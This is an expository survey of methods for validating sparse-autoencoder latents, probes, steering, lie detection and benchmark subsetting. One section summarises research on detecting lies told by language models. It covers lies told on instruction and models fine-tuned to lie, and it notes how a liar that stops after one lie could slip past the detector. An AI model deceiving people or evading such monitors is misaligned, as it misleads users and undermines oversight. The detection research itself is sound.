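*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a subtler problem called absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to some instances because a more specific latent responds to them instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may be inactive on "short" because that word has its own latent. Training rewards an SAE for using few active latents. Since "short" always begins with S, the direction of its latent can include the first-letter information, and the SAE then needs one active latent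 instead of two.

Absorption is hard to notice from a latent's description. The description "words that begin with S" fits all the top examples but doesn't show that the latent fails to fire on "short". Someone who uses a latent to detect threats could miss one specific kind of threat in the same way.

### Scoring the description in place of the latent

One test is whether the description predicts the label as well as the latent does. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what distinguishes texts with different outcomes, such as headlines that attract more or fewer clicks. They train an SAE on representations of the texts, select latents that predict the outcome, and have a language model describe each one. A language model then reads held-out texts and marks whether each description applies. The researchers use these marks, not the latents' activity,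 to predict the outcome.

The marks are yes or no, so their AUC is easy to compute:

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positive and negative texts to which the description applies. This could help with the Obama headlines. Suppose a language model finds strings of numbers in 30% of the headlines from those years and 26% of the others. The description then has an AUC of 0.52, so numbers can't explain the latent's 0.782. If the shares were 70% and 20%, the AUC would be 0.75, and numbers would be a plausible explanation. Since yes-or-no marks are coarser than the latent's activity, even a perfect description may score somewhat lower than the latent.

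It also helps to measure how often the marks agree with the latent. Suppose the latent, treated as on or off, gives the wrong label for 20% of texts, and the marks differ from the latent on 10%. The marks can then give the wrong label for at most 30% of texts, because they can be wrong only where the latent is wrong or where they differ from it. So a description that closely matches an accurate latent must also predict the label well.

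A description can predict well without matching the latent. A language model that understands French could use "mentions of living rooms" to classify the French sentences almost perfectly, although the latent's AUC on them is only 0.64. This is most likely when the description is close to the label. If the description is "text written by an AI", the language model may recognise AI writing by itself, and its score is then weak evidence about the latent.

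An accurate description of a latent can still describe something that is only correlated with the label. In the human-or-AI data, "ends in a full stop" should predict the label fairly well and match the latent closely. If it does, the test has worked, because the researcher now knows that the latent detects punctuation.

### Changing one attribute of the input

If a description is right, changing the property it refers to should change the latent's activity, and changing other things shouldn't. Researchers can often test this in text by editing a few words, as Klein did with pronouns and names in the biographies of surgeons and nurses. Changing only one attribute of an image is harder.

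Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs, a bird keeps its pose and background but one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In another 2,534 pairs, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene. They matched latents to attributes in ordinary photographs, then checked whether the matched latents turned on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

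Let Δ_add be the share of pairs in which the latents for the added attribute turn on, minus the share in which they turn off. Let Δ_rem be the same quantity for the attribute that disappears. The score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" latents turn on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "plain" latents turn off 50 times and on 10 times. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.40, and the score is 0.95. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where objects only disappear.

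The test is useful for cases like the latent that best matched "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all of tennis. Two clearly contained a ball, but one had neither a visible ball nor the label. The latent seems to respond to tennis in general. If so, it would stay active when the ball disappears from a picture of a tennis match, which the score counts as a failure. Latents matched to orange upperparts were most active on orange birds, but three of the top four had the orange on their underparts.

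The scores for untrained SAEs and for random activity were close to zero, as they should be. For trained SAEs, a good match in photographs didn't always come with a good response to the edits. When TopK SAEs were trained on the bird photographs with the image model CLIP, the match kept improving as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on scenes with CLIP, the match and the response were almost uncorrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size, which in these experiments often meant several hundred latents, though the best size varied with the type of SAE and the image model.

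The latents should also stay the same when an edit changes a different attribute. Latents matched to unchanged attributes turned on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but 21% seems high for attributes that didn't change. Editing errors may explain some of these changes. When people checked a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic check, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the bird pairs may contain an unintended or failed edit. They checked every pair of scenes by hand.

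### Association, selectivity and causal relevance in turn

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* combines several tests in a fixed order. The model estimates the direction of the neutrino behind each event in data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice whose sensors record flashes of light. Some pulses in the data are "auxiliary", meaning that no neighbouring sensor recorded a signal at about the same time, so they are more likely to be noise. The researchers looked among the SAE's 1,024 latents for some that respond to clean events, which have few auxiliary pulses, and others that respond to events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses.

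They used separate events to find candidates, confirm them and test their causal effects, and they fixed each test's criteria before running it. To pass the first test, association, a latent needed an AUC of at least 0.75.

The second test, selectivity, compares events that differ in the property but match on other things, such as the number of pulses, the total amount of light and the neutrino's true direction. The simulated data make the true direction available. The researchers used several matching schemes and required a latent to pass all that they could apply. These are four of the candidates, with results from the events used to find them:

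| Latent | Events | AUC | Over-representation in top 1% | Lowest AUC after matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 0.913 | 15.4 times | 0.818 | Kept |
| 946 | Clean | 0.601 | 15.2 times | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 195 | Auxiliary | 0.832 | 7.1 times | 0.827 | Kept |
| 261 | Auxiliary | 0.661 | 19.0 times | 0.642 | Rejected |

The fourth column shows how much more common the property is among the 1% of events that activate the latent most than among all events. A person reading the top examples would notice this difference. By this measure, latents 640 and 946 look equally good, and latent 261 looks much better than 195. But latent 946 is active on only 1.4% of events, and after matching it is barely better than guessing.

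On new events, latent 640 had an AUC of 0.911, which fell to 0.787 after the strictest matching. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones, with an AUC of 0.821, so the researchers call it a latent for "bright, clean events", which is more accurate than "clean events". When they changed the inputs, the latents' activity changed as the descriptions predict. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses lowered the activity of latent 640 and raised that of latent 195, and removing pulses at random lowered the activity of latent 640.

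Latent 973, another candidate, failed because it distinguishes bright from dim individual events with an AUC of only 0.53. Its average activity rises steadily with the amount of light, so a graph of averages alone would suggest calling it a brightness latent. The average activity of another 207 latents rose or fell consistently with the neutrino's arrival angle, but none of them passed the matched comparison.

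A description that passes these tests may still describe a feature found in only one SAE. The researchers trained three more SAEs from different random starting points. All three had a latent resembling latent 640, and two of those latents passed every matched comparison. None of the three had an auxiliary latent that passed them all, and one had no candidate. An SAE can also miss a property that the model represents. No latent at the final layer reliably tracked the depth of an event in the detector, but an SAE trained on the second layer had one with an AUC of 0.986.

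The researchers tested causal relevance last, and only for latents whose descriptions they had reason to trust. Setting latent 640 to zero changed the average error in the estimated direction by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents that are active equally often. But removing latent 640 clearly affected a second output, which the researchers had trained to estimate the size of that error.

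## Whether the model uses the selected feature

As latent 640 shows, information can be readable from a representation even if the model doesn't act on it for a particular output.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose representation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The two are equal on every input, and the model outputs x₂. A probe that reads only x₁ predicts the output perfectly, even on held-out data. But raising x₁ while leaving x₂ alone doesn't change the output, although the probe's weight suggests that raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1.

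Real probes can mislead in the same way. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' representations. But Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

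### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a more direct test, which is to remove a property from the representation and see whether the model gets worse at its own task. The method works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. If it reads only the first coordinate, the representation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).
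3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced representation to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to predict words. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94% of the time before any removal. Apart from the number of directions removed, the figures are percentages:

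| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
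| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, so BERT apparently uses the tag information. A probe could also predict phrase boundaries well, but removing information about them did not lower performance.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance to the task, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to show this. The result also depends heavily on grammatical role, which has the lowest probe accuracy and the largest drop in word accuracy. Among the other five, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop is 0.6.

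The finding about phrase boundaries is more convincing, but it applies only to the last layer. BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them at the end. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed properties from earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most at layers 5 to 7. The 12 part-of-speech tags mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers.

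The main objection is that removing one property can damage others. Each round removes one direction per label, so repeated rounds for the 41 grammatical roles removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Little information about any property can remain after that, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm.

To check for this kind of damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the step that predicts the word. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had removed more than intended. Even full recovery doesn't rule out other damage, because the retrained step may have learned to work around it.

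The kinds of errors BERT made are better evidence that the removal was fairly specific. With the 12 part-of-speech tags removed, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT's noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. One would expect such errors from a model that lacked part-of-speech information.

Removal can also be incomplete, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. When the researchers removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

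### Why activations alone don't determine the effect

Suppose the output of the two-number model is instead x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂), where t is some fixed number. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the second term is zero, and every input produces the same activations and output as before. But raising x₁ alone by 1 changes the output by t, which could be 0, 5 or −100. No correlation, difference in means or probe weight computed from these data can reveal t, however many examples there are.

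This is a simple case of what Guo and colleagues proved. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, even partly in a direction in which they never vary naturally, the data can't determine the size or the sign of its effect. The proof allows for a wide range of possible models, and knowing more about the model could rule some of them out.

It is less clear how often this applies in practice. In the experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, while the representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Almost any edit would lie mostly outside so few directions. With many more prompts, natural variation might cover much more of the edit.

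A researcher who has the model itself doesn't need to infer the effect from the activations. Let H be the activations, F(H) the output, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, and the model's developers already compute gradients of this kind in training. The estimated effect is

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)],

the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient. Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. It is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the output as a straight line near each prompt.

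The probe's prediction, ρ, is the slope that the probe fits across prompts, multiplied by the average change in the quantity it reads. The gap between the two has exactly three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e.

The Stein residual, s, is nonzero when the slope across prompts differs from the average of the slopes at individual prompts, which can happen when the output is nonlinear. The omitted-variable term, c, is nonzero when the edit doesn't change other things that normally change with the quantity the probe reads. It depends on the probe's activation pattern because the pattern, unlike the weights, shows what changes with the probe's output. The edit-gradient covariance, e, is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit every time, but usually not for ablation, which makes the largest edits where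 the latent is most active.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each:

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Estimated effect α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| x₁ = x₂ | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

In the first example, the straight line between the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The second example is the original two-number model. In the third, setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 or −1, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be right here, but the gradient estimate is wrong because the edit is too large for the straight-line approximation.

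### The gap in four models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving an antonym, adding two numbers, and working out which person in a sentence received an object. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Since a probe fitted to a whole task would mostly have compared prompts with different answers and lengths, they compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. They selected latents with FDFI, a method that tests how much each feature contributes to prediction when features are correlated. A latent selected for two tasks counts as two pairs in this table:

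| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Median size of steering effect relative to probe coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with the right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with the right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The steering effects in the second row are gradient estimates. If the probe's coefficient implies that a small push will raise the output by 1 unit, the gradient typically implies a change of 0.03 to 0.05 units.

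Noise in the coefficients could produce a gap like this, since an overestimated coefficient makes the ratio too small. Guo and colleagues therefore simulated data in which the coefficient and the effect were equal apart from noise. The simulated median ratio was typically between 7% and 23%, depending on the model, and none of 20,000 simulations for any model produced a median as low as the real one. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the overall gap, although the gap was statistically significant for only 227 of the 756 individual pairs.

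The probe scores below chance on ablation, partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30% to 37% of the pairs had a noticeable estimated effect but the probe predicted little or none, nearly always because the latent was never active on that token. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely had this problem, but they still greatly overestimated the effects, and their predicted sign differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases.

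The researchers also steered with the ten latents per task that had the largest probe coefficients. In all 380 cases, the gradient estimate was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was. This is expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push, and these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The more informative result is that the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects.

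The gradient estimate usually had the right sign even with larger pushes, where it could have failed. When the researchers pushed each FDFI-selected latent by as much as its highest activation on the evaluation prompts, the estimate had the right sign for 95% to 98% of pairs, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficient.

The difference also affects which latents a researcher would choose. At that larger push, the gradient estimate ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe coefficient. Random choice would be right in about 3.

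In another test, they selected sets of up to ten latents and removed each set on new prompts. Removing sets chosen by estimated effect changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations, by the difference in means in 24, and by FDFI in 23. But the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, and the advantage over the difference in means was no longer significant after correcting for five comparisons.

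### Selecting latents by what they make the model write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, select latents by their effect without using gradients. They first apply the model's final step, which turns a representation into next-token predictions, directly to a latent's direction. They use this method, known as the logit lens, to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then compute two scores.

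The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most.

To get the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/V)p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without. For a highly ranked token, r/V is close to zero, so an output score of 0.8 means that amplifying the latent raises the probability of one of its tokens to about 80%.

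A latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect. A latent at layer 22 whose direction favours "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When steered with it by a well-chosen amount, the model produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 2,600 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, but few latents had both. Selecting latents by the words that activate them will therefore often pick ones that are poor for steering.

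Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of favoured tokens in each steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from choosing later layers, where the average was already about 0.8 before filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens.

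AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It uses a language model to judge whether a steered text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low score on one can't be offset by the others. These are results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
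| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the results AxBench reported. Filtering multiplied the score of their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents fail, while the other methods are scored on all the concepts. The evidence supports selecting latents by output, but the benefit is probably smaller than two- to threefold.

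*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that selecting only the top scorers can miss useful parts of a concept that the SAE has split. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts with a probe direction that does affect the model's behaviour and tests whether the latents closest to that direction are responsible for the effect.

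### Whether a large effect shows what a feature means

An intervention can show that a latent affects the output, but the effect may be a poor guide to what the latent represents. Arad and colleagues steered with a latent whose direction favours "contact" and whose top-activating tokens mostly match that direction, and the model wrote about "lenses". Someone who named the latent after this effect might call it an eyewear latent. More likely, the model continued as if "contact" had just appeared in the text, since "lenses" often follows that word. Similarly, strong steering with the "primary" latent made the model repeat "school".

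The output depends on the latent and on how the rest of the model responds to it. Arad and colleagues cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who suggest describing latents by the inputs that activate them and by their effects on the output. Such a description of the contact latent would mention both words and make their relation easier to see.

The size of the edit also matters, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any model. Removing 738 random directions disrupted BERT, and very strong steering with the hair latent made Gemma write "hair" over and over. Random edits of the same size, or edits to equally active but unrelated latents, help show how much of an effect comes from disruption alone.

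An intervention can have a specific effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose t is 100 in the model with output x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂). Raising x₁ by 1 then changes the output by 100, but on natural inputs x₁ always equals x₂, so the term containing t is zero. The intervention shows how the model responds to an unnatural state, but not how it produces its usual outputs. Edits that stay close to the activations that occur on natural inputs are better evidence of what the model normally does.

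Gradient estimates also become unreliable as pushes get larger. When Guo and colleagues pushed each FDFI-selected latent by its highest activation, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4% to 24% of pairs. At five times that push, the share was 65% to 74%, and the estimate identified the strongest latent in only 5 of the 28 combinations. Gradients are therefore useful for narrowing down a large pool, but researchers still need to measure the effect at the strength they plan to use.

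A latent may also affect many behaviours. Removing one could lower the probability of "Turkish" because the latent represents Turkey, represents languages in general, or helps the model write grammatical English. Guo and colleagues measured only the probability of the correct answer, which can't distinguish these cases. On Gemma-2-9B, 287 different latents filled the 481 places across their tasks, which suggests that tasks often share latents.

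The obvious way to check a latent's description is to measure both outputs that should change if the description is right and outputs that shouldn't. A latent for Turkey should affect answers about the country's capital and language, but have little effect on answers about Lebanon. A latent for languages should affect answers about the languages of both countries. Latent 640's effect on the model's estimate of its own error fits the latent's description, because clean events should be easier to reconstruct.

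The absence of an effect can also be misleading. Suppose a model's output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and the two are always equal. Lowering either one alone doesn't change the output, so two separate ablations would suggest that the model uses neither, but lowering both does change it. Latents that carry overlapping information could behave the same way, so researchers have to remove them together as well as one at a time before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

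## Benchmark questions chosen because they predict a score

A model's answers to questions are features too, and collecting them doesn't require access to its activations. Researchers have used such answers to detect lies and to estimate a model's score on a long benchmark from a small part of it. In both cases, a question is useful because the answer predicts something, as with the items on the MMPI.

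### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right answer when asked in the ordinary way. Their detector works like this:

1. Take a conversation that may end in a lie, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in London.
2. Ask the model a fixed yes-or-no question that has nothing to do with the claim, and record the answer.
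3. Return the conversation to the point just after the claim and ask the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
4. Give the 48 answers to a logistic regression, which weights them, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the claim was a lie.

They trained the regression on GPT-3.5, using 1,280 lies told on instruction and 1,280 honest answers, with 30% of the data held out. They wrote the questions ad hoc and did not tune them, so the questions were not selected by score. But the regression weights determined how much each question counted and whether "yes" or "no" pointed to a lie.

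Of the 48 questions, 24 are about lying, for example whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Another 10 are about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. One is in an invented language, and another is a request to pick yes or no at random. In the MMPI's terms, the questions about lying are obvious items and the ambiguous ones are subtle items. The most obvious question, whether the model had just lied, was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

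The researchers also trained a separate detector on each kind of question. In this table, the first AUC in each cell uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and the one in brackets uses only its answers:

| Test | About lying | Factual | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers from GPT-3.5 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| Lies about one topic only | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.68) | 0.99 (0.55) |
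| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.85 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.53) | 0.81 (0.62) |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.44) | 0.53 (0.57) |
| Other models told to lie | 0.91 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.78) |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 (0.88) | 0.97 (0.89) | 0.92 (0.85) |

The three kinds of question look equally good on held-out answers from GPT-3.5 but differ on other data. Factual questions do badly when a model lies about only one topic, presumably because it still answers questions about other topics, such as Venezuela, truthfully. Ambiguous questions do surprisingly well in most of the tests, but on the second and third rows they need the probabilities, which someone chatting with a model often can't see.

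The full detector, using answers alone, had an AUC above 0.99 on topics left out of its training, 0.76 on the role-play scenarios, and 0.42 when the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. On nine versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to lie, its AUC ranged from 0.46 to 1.00 and was 0.9 or higher for six of them. This is impressive transfer for a detector trained on one model and one way of producing lies, but labelled data is still needed because some of the tests would have needed a different cut-off.

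### What the answers reveal

Like deception probes, the detector might respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lying itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues think they have ruled this out because the detector also works on fine-tuned models, which receive no such instruction. But they fine-tuned those models on dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always tells the truth and "Assistant 2" always lies, and then used the two names to get honest answers and lies. With these models, the detector could be responding to the name instead.

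Their other experiments suggest that the detector responds to how likely the model is to lie in its next answers. Its output had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.96 with that probability. It raised false alarms when the conversation contained an instruction to lie but no lie. It also missed lies when a further instruction told the model to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

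The detector therefore seems to measure a readiness to go on lying, which usually accompanies a lie in these data. A model that lies once for a reason and then answers everything else honestly would separate the two. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that more capable liars may behave like this and that the method might need to change. (They also report that the detector predicts how a model will respond to two similar instructions to stop lying. As printed, though, the model lied more after the instruction for which the detector predicted less lying, so the figures support the claim only if two of them are swapped.)

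The researchers don't know why ambiguous questions predict the score, or why they do so for several different models. Under Meehl's 1945 argument, the questions can be used without an explanation, but without one it is hard to guess which future models' scores they will fail to predict.

### Choosing a small part of a benchmark

The same approach can save money. Running a large model on a demanding benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and developers may want to repeat the test many times during training. If they have results from many earlier models, they can look for a few questions that predict the full score.

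One way to choose the questions is cross-validated subsampling. A researcher draws many random subsets of questions, fits a regression on some of the models to predict the full score from each subset, and measures the error on the other models. The researcher keeps the subset with the smallest error and measures its error again on models not used in the selection. The benchmark metabench combines subsampling with a statistical model of the questions. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reports that metabench reduced the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, to less than 3% of its size, using results from more than 5,000 models.

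Another way is to choose representative questions. The researcher groups questions that the same models tend to get right, asks a new model only one question from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. Suppose 100 questions form groups of 60, 30 and 10. A model that gets the questions from the first and third groups right and the one from the second wrong has an estimated score of 60 + 10, or 70%. The Anchor Points method groups questions directly by past models' results, while tinyBenchmarks groups them by properties estimated from the results of 319 models.

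### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Those estimated properties come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. A researcher estimates a and b for every question, and the ability θ of every model, from a table of past results.

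How much a question helps to estimate a model's ability is its Fisher information,

I = a²P(1 − P).

Suppose question A has a = 1 and b = 1, and question B has a = 2 and b = 3. For a model with ability 1, P is 0.5 on A and 0.018 on B, so the information is 0.25 from A and 4 × 0.018 × 0.982, or 0.07, from B. B discriminates more sharply, but it is so hard for this model that a wrong answer provides little information about its ability. For a model with ability 3, the information is 0.10 from A and 1 from B.

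The standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen questions like A give a standard error of 0.5 for the model with ability 1, but 0.77 for the model with ability 3. So a subset chosen for one year's models can be less precise for the next year's stronger models, even if none of its questions is flawed.

Adaptive testing reduces this problem. After each answer, it updates the estimate of the model's ability and selects the most informative question at that level. A fixed subset is simpler and gives every model the same questions, but those questions have to suit all the models.

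### How much selection gains over random questions

Random questions sometimes estimate a benchmark score better than questions chosen for that purpose. For a model that would get 60% of a benchmark right, the average error is about 4.6 percentage points with 71 random questions and about 2.3 with 287. Bean and colleagues measured errors of 4.2 and 2.1 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they drew the same share of questions from each of the six benchmarks. The main tinyBenchmarks method, which uses item response theory, had errors of 3.5 and 2.7, so it did better than random selection with the smaller sample and worse with the larger one.

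Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern on six safety benchmarks, where a "correct" response is a safe one. They fitted the two-parameter model to some of the models, chose questions, and checked how well the chosen questions ranked ten held-out models. The last three columns show the rank correlation with the full benchmark. For the first five benchmarks, the number asked is the smallest tested at which adaptive selection reached 0.90:

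| Benchmark | All questions | Asked | Adaptive | Fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

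On AIR-Bench, six selected questions can replace all 5,694 for some purposes. But the advantage of selected questions over random ones almost disappears at about 50 questions, less than 1% of the benchmark. On HarmBench, selected questions had no advantage. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough for a correlation of 0.90, which adaptive selection didn't reach even with more than 3,000.

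SafetyBench had results from only 29 models. Ten were held out, leaving 19 from which to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 questions, so many of the estimates must have been poor. The selection may also have been too narrow, because a version that had to draw evenly from four difficulty levels reached 0.91.

A subset with a rank correlation of 0.90 can easily rank the wrong model as safest. If ten models swap places in neighbouring pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation is still 0.94. Spagliardi and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so their test doesn't show how well the subsets would work on models stronger than any used for selection.

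In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) reports worse results for selection, using 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When models were ranked by their accuracy on 200 questions, τ was 0.53 for questions chosen for their Fisher information and 0.88 for random questions. Averaging the information over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty raised τ for the chosen questions to 0.77. With 1,000 questions, τ was 0.87 for this method and about 0.89 for random questions.

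The likely cause is that how much information a question gives depends on the model's ability, as questions A and B illustrate. By the usual estimate, 88% of the questions gave almost no information at the strongest model's ability, and 70% gave almost none at the weakest model's. Mandujano Reyes adds that the reference ranking came from the same questions and the same fitted model, so almost any reasonable sample could recover it. That is a fair point, and selected questions might do better against an outside ranking, but many subsets are meant to recover the full benchmark's ranking. The study is also small, and only two of the 66 pairs of models could be told apart with confidence even on the full data.

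### What a subset inherits

A subset of questions that predicts the total score measures whatever the total score measures. In the biology part of WMDP, for example, a model counts as safe when it fails questions related to biological weapons. A weak model can therefore look safer than a strong one that refuses to help with such weapons, and a subset that reproduces the ranking perfectly will also rank the weak model as safer.

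In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared the results of more than 4,000 models on five benchmarks with a separate ranking by helpfulness, produced by a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings). For models with more than 13 billion parameters, the benchmarks' overall score had a rank correlation of 0.25 with helpfulness. The correlation was 0.24 for a subset of questions chosen by metabench's method and 0.26 for one chosen by tinyBenchmarks' method, so the subsets were about as weak a guide to helpfulness as the full benchmarks.

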